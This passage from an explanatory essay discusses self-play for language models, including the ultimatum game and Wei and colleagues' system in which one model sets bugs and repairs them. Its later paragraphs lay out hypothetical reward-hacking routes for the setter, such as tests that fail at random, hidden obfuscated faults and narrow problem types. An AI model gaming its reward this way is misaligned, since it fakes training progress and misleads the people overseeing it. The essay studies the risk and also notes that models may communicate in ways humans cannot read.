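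Even a reason that passes this test reveals more about means than ends. "This wins the rook" explains why a move is useful to someone who wants to win. Saying "I want to win" adds little, because people who write about chess constantly say or imply it, and a model trained on their writing would reproduce it whatever determined its moves. A model may also say something sensible and not act on it, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro said it should measure the blocks again but didn't.

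### Self-play outside zero-sum games

Most tasks for language models are not two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so self-play lacks the theoretical guarantee it has in chess and Go. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 coins, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A player who cares only about coins should accept any positive offer, so a program trained against copies of itself can learn to offer a single coin. People often reject such offers as unfair, and the program would then earn nothing, even though its offer is optimal against copies of itself.

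Wei and colleagues use this example to argue that self-play alone will not teach a model to deal well with people, for the same reason Bakhtin and colleagues had already found in Diplomacy. They expect self-play to degrade the model's language too, because two copies of a model can communicate efficiently in ways no human understands.

Their own system uses self-play of a different kind. One model plays two roles, putting bugs into real programs and then repairing them. The repairing role makes eight attempts at each bug. If a share $s$ of them succeeds, the role that set the bug earns $1 - 1.8s$, except that it gets −0.8 when every attempt fails. It is therefore best to set bugs that are hard but not impossible. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the expected reward is

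$$1 - 1.8\,p - 1.8\,(1-p)^8$$

which is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. (Wei and colleagues give the best target as around 0.2.)

A clever enough setter could reach this target, and so earn the maximum reward, without teaching the solver anything useful. It could write a test that ignores the program and fails at random 74% of the time. If the rules forbid randomness, the test can pass or fail each repair based on a number computed from the repair's text. If the setter may not touch the tests, it can hide a random fault in the program and scramble the code until nobody can find the fault. Even a setter that poses only genuine problems could stick to one narrow type, such as multiplication, and add digits as the solver improves.

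An opponent in Go can't do this, because it must play by fixed rules and gains only by winning. The bug-setting role partly makes the rules, and its reward depends on the solver's success rate, whether or not the solver learns anything about software. More self-play would therefore increase the pressure to set useless problems, whereas in chess or Go it generally improves play.

These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues do not report that their model found them. Over 150 training steps, the share of real software problems it could solve rose by 10.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 7.8 on another. The results were almost as good when they rewarded the setter only for producing valid bugs, regardless of the solver's success rate, so the setter had apparently learned little about exploiting its reward. They recommend tying self-play to real programs and keeping it short,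 so that it ends before the setter gets good at exploiting its reward.
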